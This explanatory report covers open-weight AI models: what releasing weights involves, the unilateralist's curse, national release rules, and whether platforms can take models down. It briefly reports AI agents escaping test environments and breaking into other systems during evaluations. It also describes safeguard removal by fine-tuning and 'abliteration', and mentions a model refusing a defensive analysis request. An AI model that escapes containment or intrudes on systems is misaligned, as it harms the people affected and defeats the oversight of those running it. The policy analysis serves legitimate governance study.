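# Open-weight AI models and the country with the most lenient release rules

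## What does publishing a model's weights involve, and who can do it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, for anyone to download. Companies in several countries now publish such models, and the best are within months of the strongest closed models, whose developers keep the weights and let others use the models through a service. Governments have not settled how to treat the practice, though some encourage it. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

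A release rule is any law or official practice that permits, forbids, delays or sets conditions on the publication of weights. Because files cross borders, a country that forbids publication may still receive every model that another country lets out. Some people conclude that the most lenient release rule anywhere governs everybody. How true this is depends partly on what a release hands over and partly on how many organisations have a model worth releasing.

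### What the weights are

A large language model such as GPT or Claude is a network of small calculating units arranged in layers. Every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. Text enters the network as numbers, each layer multiplies and adds them according to its weights, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next word. At the start of training the weights are close to random, so the predictions are useless. Over billions or trillions of examples, an algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

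The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, which needs less computing, teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate file.

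A trained model is stored as a set of files. A developer that offers hosted access keeps the files and charges customers to send text to its machines and receive replies. The developer can log or filter requests, close accounts, or replace the model. Someone who has the files can run the model offline and unmonitored, train it further on new material, and share it.

Customers ask for weights because they want those freedoms. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it cited customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Bengio and colleagues note that people adapt open-weight models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, and that sensitive data can stay on the user's own machine.

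### From closed model to full release

Developers can choose from many levels of access, from keeping a model completely secret to releasing everything. At the most closed level, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all. The next level is hosted access, through an app or an interface that lets other software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

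A gated download goes much further, because the developer gives the files to applicants it has approved. After that, the restriction holds only if none of them shares the files. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week a copy was circulating on file-sharing networks. A full release lets anyone download the files.

Developers can move along this range in steps. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its own apps on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. It released them on that date. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends staged release of this general kind, since a developer that still controls access can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Moonshot AI had only twelve days to do so before it released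 the weights.

Open weights are also different from open source, though politicians and companies often call open-weight models "open source". In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves that term for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. Nearly all the famous releases don't meet that standard. Mozilla checked sixteen notable ones and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's standard definition asks for. Complete releases do exist, including a Swiss public consortium's model, published with its weights, data and training code.

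The missing data matters to anyone who wants to reproduce a model or find out what went into it, but not to someone who only wants to run or change it. This is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to weights as what matters most for governance. A law that covered only "open source AI" in the strict sense would miss almost every model that governments worry about.

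A licence can set conditions on a model's use and give the developer grounds to sue, but it does not stop the files from running for someone who ignores it. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which allows nearly anything. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and Meta's licences forbid certain uses. Google's terms for its early Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, though Google cannot reach a copy on a disconnected machine. Lambert notes that courts have tested little of this. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

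### Copying, recall and safeguards

Copying weights costs almost nothing compared with producing them. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which effectively means 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. That fits on one ordinary large hard drive and takes a little over six hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and its owner can copy it again.

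For the same reason, a developer cannot take a release back. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, counted about 410,000 downloads of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 within a month of its release in September 2026. Such counts include repeat and automated downloads, so fewer people than that have a full copy, but one person willing to share it is enough to keep the model available. A hosting platform can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users but not determined ones, who can still get the model elsewhere.

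The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people install it. If a developer discovers after release that its model is too dangerous, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) offers only measures in the surrounding ecosystem, because the release cannot be undone.

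Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. A closed service can rely on the model's own refusals, filters that scan requests and replies, and staff who close abusive accounts. Only the refusals are certain to come with the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Bengio and colleagues find safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, though they acknowledge that many users lack both the skill and the motive. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model for harmless purposes, in ways that standard tests often missed.

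Developers can reduce the risk from missing safeguards by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The filtering lowered the new model's score by about a tenth but left it far more capable at hacking than its predecessor. The test does not show how hard it would be for someone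 else to teach the model the missing material.

### Downloading is not the same as using

Few of the people who could download Kimi K3.1 Pro could run it. A model answers at a useful speed only when its weights are in the memory of fast chips. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model's 2.8 terabytes of weights alone would fill thirty-five of them. Compression can shrink the files, but it usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

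The developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that releasing the weights lets such a company use computing capacity that other firms have already built. A model can also be tied to particular hardware. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch wrote that it was unclear how easily other companies could run it at first, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

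Still, the need for hardware is a weaker barrier than it looks, because people can rent it. In Amazon's tests, an average software task on Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $1.58. Many open-weight models are also far smaller. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times the size of others, and Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. Hardware is a barrier mainly for the largest models, which also concern regulators most. It limits those models to people with a budget and access to a data centre.

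### Marginal risk

Arguments over whether to release a model are usually about its marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If a dozen downloadable models can already help with some harmful task, a thirteenth that is no better at it adds little. The estimate depends heavily on which models are used for comparison. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open-weight model, solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%. The marginal risk of releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro looks close to zero when it is compared with DeepSeek's model, but large when it is compared with Kimi K3. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound over successive releases into a substantial one, even when each looked acceptable by itself. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*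 asks developers to weigh added risk against added benefit, and accepts that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

### Who publishes near-frontier weights

Almost anyone can upload weights, and people who have retrained somebody else's model often do. Özcan and colleagues put the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for such downloads, at more than 200,000 in July 2025. Publishing the weights of a model near the frontier (the highest capability any model has reached at the time) requires having such a model, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone could avoid that cost by stealing the weights, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

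That leaves few developers. The table lists the main ones as of early December 2026, with the scores Amazon published for their models on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks. Amazon has a competing product and ran most of these tests itself.

| Developer | Country | Open-weight model | DeepSWE (%) | Terminal-Bench Science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
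| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash | no score | no score |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small | 67.3 | 2.9 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| IFM | United Arab Emirates | K2-Horizon-375B | no score | no score |
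| *Anthropic, for comparison* | *United States* | *Claude Fable 5.2 (closed)* | *75.2* | *70.2* |

How close open-weight models are to the frontier depends on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Anthropic's best closed model at software engineering but gets about half its score in science. In October it scored 55 on the broader Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the closest any open-weight model had come. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model on 3 December, about three months behind the closed leaders by the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The strongest open-weight model from the United States was Ergo.

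The other two countries are further back. Mistral put the trillion-parameter Large 4 on Hugging Face on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). It trails the Chinese and American leaders on both tests. IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released K2-Horizon in September. Interconnects lists K2-Horizon at 37.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 48.6 for GLM-5.3, so calling it "near-frontier" is generous.

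Several other companies, including Alibaba and MiniMax in China and Nvidia in the United States, publish weights but don't lead the field. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models, but they keep their most capable ones on their own servers, as Anthropic does with Claude. For now, the most capable models are ones whose developers choose not to publish the weights.

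## Why might the most lenient country's rule decide for every country?

The idea that one country's release rule decides for everyone rests on five premises:

1. Once someone publishes weights, people in any country can download them, and nobody can recall the copies.
2. A country that forbids release has no other way to stop people from using those copies.
3. At least one country permits release.
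4. A developer in that country has a model worth publishing and wants to publish it.
5. No other country can stop that developer.

If all five hold, the model becomes available everywhere as soon as the permissive country allows it, and stricter rules elsewhere change nothing.

Premise 1 is the hardest to dispute. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which argues for open models at the highest level of ability, grants that it may be impossible to withdraw a model once it is released. The only counterargument is that platforms can take a model down, but this only makes it harder to find.

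Laws on use count against premise 2, because a state that cannot keep the files out may still punish what people do with them or regulate the companies that run models for others. Premise 3 would be false if every country with a strong developer agreed to forbid release. The lag of open models behind closed ones is relevant to premise 4, since a permissive rule has no effect in a country where nobody has a strong model. Export law and market power count against premise 5, because a country that controls the chips a foreign developer needs, or the customers it wants, may be able to influence what that developer publishes.

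Some critics accept all five premises but don't mind the result, because they think publishing weights does more good than harm. Whether it does probably depends on the model's abilities. For models capable enough to raise the risk of pandemics, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing the weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to GDP, beyond what hosted access already adds, to make up for the expected damage. It suggests that the gain is probably smaller. The essay also recognizes that open weights help researchers outside the AI companies work on keeping AI systems under control, because they can study the weights directly.

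### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a general reason to expect that someone will publish a model even if most of those able to do so think it unwise. In its example, twenty countries can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for all twenty.

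Every country in this scenario wants what is best for the world and none is reckless, but their estimates of what is best differ, and the most optimistic country's decision affects them all. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that n actors could each release a model, and that each does so with probability p, independently of the others. One actor holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases is therefore

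1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of five actors independently has a 10% chance of releasing a model, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases it. The chance of release rises to 65% with ten actors and 88% with twenty, even though each actor is as cautious as before.

Bostrom and colleagues also model where p comes from. Each actor estimates the initiative's value, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the initiative is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five.

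An actor who understands this can correct for it by acting only when its estimate is above a higher threshold. In a version of the model where true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is not zero but 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

Developers who obey national law no longer decide alone. But Bostrom and colleagues argued in 2016 that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws only recreates the problem between nations, because the nation with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Their argument concerns risky initiatives in general and is close to the claim about lenient release rules.

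The unilateralist's curse applies only to initiatives that do more harm than good. If publishing a model is beneficial on balance, it helps to have many developers able to do it, because one or two overcautious ones cannot deprive everyone else. The analysis also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, which fits companies poorly. The formula holds whatever the developers' motives, but the remedy does not, because a developer that expects to profit from a release has little reason to raise its threshold when others disagree.

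### When decisions are not independent

The formula multiplies the actors' chances together, which is correct only if they decide independently. Developers of open-weight models often don't, for at least three reasons.

A government can decide for all the developers in its territory. If the eight main publishers of strong open-weight models decided independently, each with a 10% chance of releasing a model, the chance of at least one release would be 57%. If the governments of their four countries decided instead, each with a 10% chance of permitting release, the chance would be 34%. These numbers only illustrate the effect of grouping developers by country, since in reality all four governments have let their developers publish.

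China is the clearest case of one government decision covering several companies. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in any of them. If officials changed their minds, all three companies might have to stop releasing weights at the same time.

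Developers also copy each other. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Z.ai's product director, Li Zixuan, said the success of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model changed the leadership's thinking. Imitation can't prompt the first release, but it makes later ones more likely, so a government that persuades one publisher to stop may find that others have taken its place.

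Third, developers judge marginal risk against the same existing models. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained them to perform malicious tasks and tested the results. It concluded that they were not "substantially" more dangerous than what was already available, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI could therefore point to those models to argue that its own added little risk, and the next developer can point to OpenAI's models to argue the same.

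When developers share the same judgement, one is less likely to make a mistake alone, but all of them are more likely to make it together. If five developers each had a 10% chance of deciding to publish a model and decided independently, the chance of at least one release would be 41%. If they always reached the same conclusion, that chance would fall to 10%, but any release would involve all five.

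### Who publishes first

The formula gives the chance that somebody publishes, but not when. The timing depends as much on the strength of each country's developers as on its law. A country with no release rule has nothing to publish if it lacks a capable developer, and an excellent developer may publish before anyone else even if its country requires strict testing.

For each country with a developer willing to publish, take the date on which that developer reaches a given capability and add the delay that the law imposes. A ban counts as an endless delay. The world gets the weights at the earliest of these sums:

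release date = the smallest value of (date reached + legal delay).

Suppose three countries reach the same capability at different times, and each has a developer who will publish as soon as the law permits.

| Country | Reaches the capability | Release rule | Earliest publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Ban | Never |
| B | Month 7 | Three months of testing | Month 10 |
| C | Month 12 | No rule | Month 12 |

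B's developer publishes the model at month 10, making it available worldwide. C has the most lenient rule of the three countries, but its developer has nothing to release until month 12, so even a year of required testing in C would not change the date the world gets the model.

Country A's ban did not stop people from getting the model, even in A, because they can download it from country B. But it delayed the release by ten months, since A's developer would otherwise have published the model at month 0. The value of that delay depends on how people use the time, for example whether they repair software that the model could help to attack.

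B has less influence than A because C is close behind B. If B also bans release, the worldwide release date moves from month 10 to month 12 and C becomes the source. The most lenient rule decides for everyone only in this case, when both stronger countries ban release. Compared with having no rule, B can delay worldwide release by at most five months, so any longer testing period has the same effect as a ban.

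The example treats the three dates as fixed, but in practice one country's choices can change another's date. A's ban covers only weights, so A's developer can still sell hosted access from month 0. Developers in B could then train their own model on the hosted model's answers (distillation) and might reach the capability before month 7. People outside A may also use the hosted model for most of a year before anyone can download an equal one. At month 10, they gain the ability to run such a model privately and remove its safeguards.

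The number of possible publishers also grows over time. At month 0 only A's developer could publish, but by month 12 developers in all three countries could. If capable developers keep appearing and each has some chance of publishing, a ban in the leading country delays the release but is unlikely to prevent it permanently.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how few people may have a say in releasing a model. On 16 July the company announced the model on its Kimi website, opened hosted access, and promised the full weights by 27 July. It published them on 27 July. The accompanying statement, carried by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, also announced a technical report and the release of software that Moonshot had used in training. Other developers therefore received help building their next models as well as a copy of this one.

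Governments had eleven days' public notice of the release, but only Moonshot and the Chinese authorities could have cancelled it. Hugging Face could have refused to host the files, though Moonshot could have put them elsewhere.

Eight days before Moonshot's announcement, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits. The talks, led by the Ministry of Commerce, covered both open and closed models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), though any limits might apply only to future models or never take effect. The day after the announcement, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster points out that Xi also called for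 security and control in the same speech, so it did not commit China to permitting every later release.

The US government had no comparable power. Cheung and Wang write that it has no legal tool for controlling model weights. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

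Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists other measures that US officials discussed after the announcement, including emergency powers to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, and warning letters from regulators. These measures would have applied to buyers and users in the United States. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that everyone outside the country could still have downloaded the files. The measures would not have prevented Moonshot from uploading them, and other governments had even less influence over the release.

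The United States could affect how soon Moonshot had a model to release. Since 2022 its export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, which may have slowed Moonshot down. US officials alleged that Moonshot had evaded those controls and had also trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models, and the researcher Nathan Lambert said that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to make a difference. In the three-country example, this means the United States could try to delay a Chinese developer in reaching a capability, and China could then add a legal delay before release.

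Moonshot's release of K3's weights doesn't fit the simple claim that the most lenient law decides. Moonshot itself said K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so American companies had already reached its general level, and no US law prevented them from publishing their weights. China's government could stop a release and was openly considering limits. Permissive law made the release possible, but the weights came from China because Moonshot wanted to publish and its American rivals did not. Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish, since it was short of computing power and stood to gain from letting other companies run the model.

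### Does restriction push risk into less supervised places?

A national ban could fail, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that it may also backfire. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who lose access to good open-weight models to look for substitutes. They may use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Activity would then move from places where someone can partly audit it to places where almost nobody can. Gomes limits the claim to restrictions that come without a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services.

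Gomes's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. A smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 in breach of US export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using public AI tools that their organisation had banned. Gomes also cites the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million public models, and software that lets people run such models at home.

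These examples show that people evade bans on things that are available somewhere. Smugglers could buy the chips, and employees could open the banned tools in a browser. But people can't get a copy of a model that nobody has published unless they steal it. Hugging Face hosts many open models, but their number doesn't show that any restriction drove people to them.

In the three-country example, nobody can download a model of the relevant ability until month 10, so people who want one must use a weaker open-weight model or a hosted service that A's developer can monitor. A's ban has therefore moved the use of models at that level towards supervision. After month 10, people in A can run B's model unsupervised, but if A had permitted release, they could have run A's model unsupervised from month 0. The ban leaves them worse off in this respect only if B's model is more dangerous than A's would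 have been.

The most lenient country's rule could decide for every country. Özcan and colleagues point out that a few weeks after OpenAI published gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable safety tests. A ban that applied only to OpenAI would have stopped the one company of the three that had presented such tests and left the other two free to publish. However, hundreds of gpt-oss versions with their safeguards removed soon appeared online. OpenAI's tests helped it estimate how dangerous such versions would be, but did not prevent anyone from making them.

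A better example of displacement came in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model refused because its safeguards treated the request as a hacking attempt. According to Just Security, Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A restriction on one model led a user to switch to a less supervised one, which was possible only because Z.ai had already published a capable substitute. Because Hugging Face was defending itself, the case is weak evidence on whether displacement increases harm.

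Gomes also argues that withholding weights addresses only part of the problem, since people can remove safeguards from closed models too. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using as few as ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. However, a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and keeps control of the altered model.

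Gomes concedes that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain. How much displacement cancels depends on what else people can download. A ban on releasing a model that is no better than a dozen existing ones will mostly change which model people use. If the banned model is months ahead of every open alternative, people who want its abilities without supervision have no substitute until another developer catches up and publishes its own model.

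## Can hosting platforms and cloud companies take a published model out of circulation?

Hosting platforms and cloud companies can make a published model much harder to find and run, but they can't retrieve the copies people already have. Whether that is enough depends on whom a government wants to stop.

These companies have influence because there are few of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, describes Hugging Face as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power that large models need. All four companies are chokepoints, places in the supply or use of a model that few actors control and the law can reach.

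### Where the copies go

If a Chinese developer publishes a large model on Hugging Face, people soon copy it to other places, and each place has different organisations that could remove or block it.

| Where the copy is | Who could remove or block it | Whose law applies | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's page on Hugging Face | The developer or Hugging Face | United States and European Union | Every copy made before the removal |
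| Other accounts and smaller platforms | Each platform, once it finds the copy | The platform's home country | Copies under names that nobody recognises |
| ModelScope and other Chinese platforms | Alibaba or another Chinese operator | China | Copies outside China |
| Peer-to-peer networks | No central operator | Each sharer's country | The whole model, while enough people share it |
| A cloud company's menu of models | The cloud company | Its home country and wherever it has data centres | The weights, which customers can run elsewhere |
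| Privately owned machines | The owner, or police with a warrant | The owner's country | Copies on machines that nobody finds |

The table shows who could act if a law required it, but current US law probably does not let the government order a takedown.

Some backups are on the same platform as the original. A Hugging Face account called *backups* holds copies of other developers' models, including a DeepSeek model with 685 billion parameters. In the account's description, the account holder says the platform's storage system shouldn't need extra space for the duplicates and asks Hugging Face not to delete the account. Backups like these protect users if a developer withdraws a model, but not if Hugging Face removes every copy it can find.

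Chinese platforms are the largest gap in any American takedown. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* mentions that China has banned Hugging Face. Because of the ban, developers there also publish on domestic sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The US government could not order Alibaba to remove a model, though the Chinese authorities could. If Hugging Face removes a model, someone in the United States may only need to download it from a Chinese site instead.

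Peer-to-peer networks have no central server from which anyone could delete a model's files. Programs such as BitTorrent split a file into pieces, which users send directly to one another. Police or copyright owners can pursue individual sharers and close the sites that list what is available, but the file survives as long as the remaining sharers have all the pieces between them. Keeping all the pieces available is easier for a popular small model than for one that takes up terabytes on every sharer's disk.

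Copies of a model are harder to recognise when people have altered the weights. A platform can find exact copies by their hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Renaming a file leaves the hash unchanged, but changing even one weight produces a different hash. A search for exact matches therefore misses compressed or fine-tuned versions, and the platform has to compare the weights more closely or rely on descriptions and complaints.

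### What past takedowns achieved

In two early cases, the models remained available after takedowns. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an extremist message board. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies remained on other sites. After Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, which took down a script for downloading the weights, but the weights continued to circulate through BitTorrent.

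Meta could object on copyright grounds because its licence did not let recipients share the files. A developer that publishes under a permissive licence gives up that option. Microsoft withdrew its speech model VibeVoice in September 2025 after finding that people were using it in ways the company had not intended. The model's MIT licence allowed anyone to redistribute it, and the person behind the "backups" account was among those who kept a copy online. In 2026 Microsoft also took down its Mage-Flow image models, and users shared mirrors in response, according to 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*.

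The best measurement of re-uploading comes from image models. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing such models, banned those that reproduce the likeness of real people. Users had made sexual images with them without consent. Civitai acted under pressure from payment companies, not on a government order. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of people then joined a channel on the chat service Discord to save the models, and some shared software that uploaded them to Hugging Face in batches.

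Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich recorded at least 50,000 models that Civitai deleted. Using their list, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them, about a tenth, on Hugging Face by July. The true share that survived is probably higher, since the count covers only one platform and leaves out copies on people's own computers. But these models are usually small add-on files, which are much easier to re-upload than a frontier model.

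Civitai's ban made the surviving models harder to find. People re-uploaded them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so searching there for a celebrity's name would not find them. A user had to know about a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new location. That website accepted hashes, which Hugging Face could have used to find exact copies itself. However, 404 Media noted that Hugging Face's content policy did not explicitly ban models of real people.

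Hugging Face has been inconsistent about which models it removes. During Joe Biden's presidency it removed several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Biden, 404 Media reported. In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on the platform would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Some past takedowns therefore failed because the platform tried to remove so little, and they don't show how much a platform could do if it tried harder.

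In October 2026, in a case closer to the concerns about frontier models, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive hacking. The creator had "abliterated" the model by finding and removing the small part of the network that controls refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same creator stayed up, available to anyone who accepted its conditions. By 11 November, a week after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the creator was also advertising an unrestricted version of that model.

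In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. Its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but someone who removes a model's refusals may have other purposes. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others. If it removed that model because of its advertised purpose, the creator could get round the rule by describing the same weights more neutrally.

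Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished product to everyone is different. If a platform removed all 6,500, each user would have to remove the safeguards or find someone who had. Free tools automate much of that work, so the extra effort would deter some people but few with technical skills.

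### MacCarthy's case for a ban

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for using these chokepoints deliberately. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review for AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the review to cover them and become mandatory. Because a mandatory review needs some penalty for failure, MacCarthy would ban dangerous models that fail.

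The usual reply is that such a ban would be unenforceable. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

MacCarthy answers that most people need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights and a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and a US ban could cover all of these companies. The model would still exist, but using it would become like buying stolen credit card numbers, which ordinary companies don't do even though they could. MacCarthy also points out that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images without expecting everyone to obey.

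A published model is more like pirated media or abuse images than like a gun, because anyone can duplicate the files, and seizing one copy leaves the others in circulation. Laws against pirated media and abuse images haven't eliminated the files, but the laws keep them off mainstream services and give police grounds to act against people who share them. A ban on a model could plausibly do the same.

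How much a ban would help depends on whether harm rises with the number of users or a single user can cause it. MacCarthy gives examples of both. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment. Accidents like these could happen to any customer, so a ban that cut users by 80% might cut accidents by about as much.

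MacCarthy also describes an open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, that answered a request for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic. For this kind of risk, a large reduction in users may achieve very little. Suppose that twenty groups could use a model for a serious attack, and that a ban gives each an independent 80% chance of failing to get or run it. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly expects that restricting access won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors, and warns that it may favour large AI companies.

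A ban would also block legitimate uses. In July 2026, Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse an attack. A business in the same position would lose that option if the model had failed the review, while an attacker abroad might still have it.

People download popular models so quickly that a takedown after a month of testing would come too late to prevent wide copying. If the review came before release, Hugging Face could refuse to host a model that failed, and far fewer Americans would have a copy. This would work for American developers, who would have to wait for the result, but a Chinese developer could publish on ModelScope without waiting.

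MacCarthy accepts this limit and says the real enforcement problem is facilities, companies and customers outside US jurisdiction. MacCarthy proposes seeking China's cooperation, with access to the US market as leverage. Without China's help, a ban could still reduce ordinary use in the United States, but it would not take the model out of circulation.

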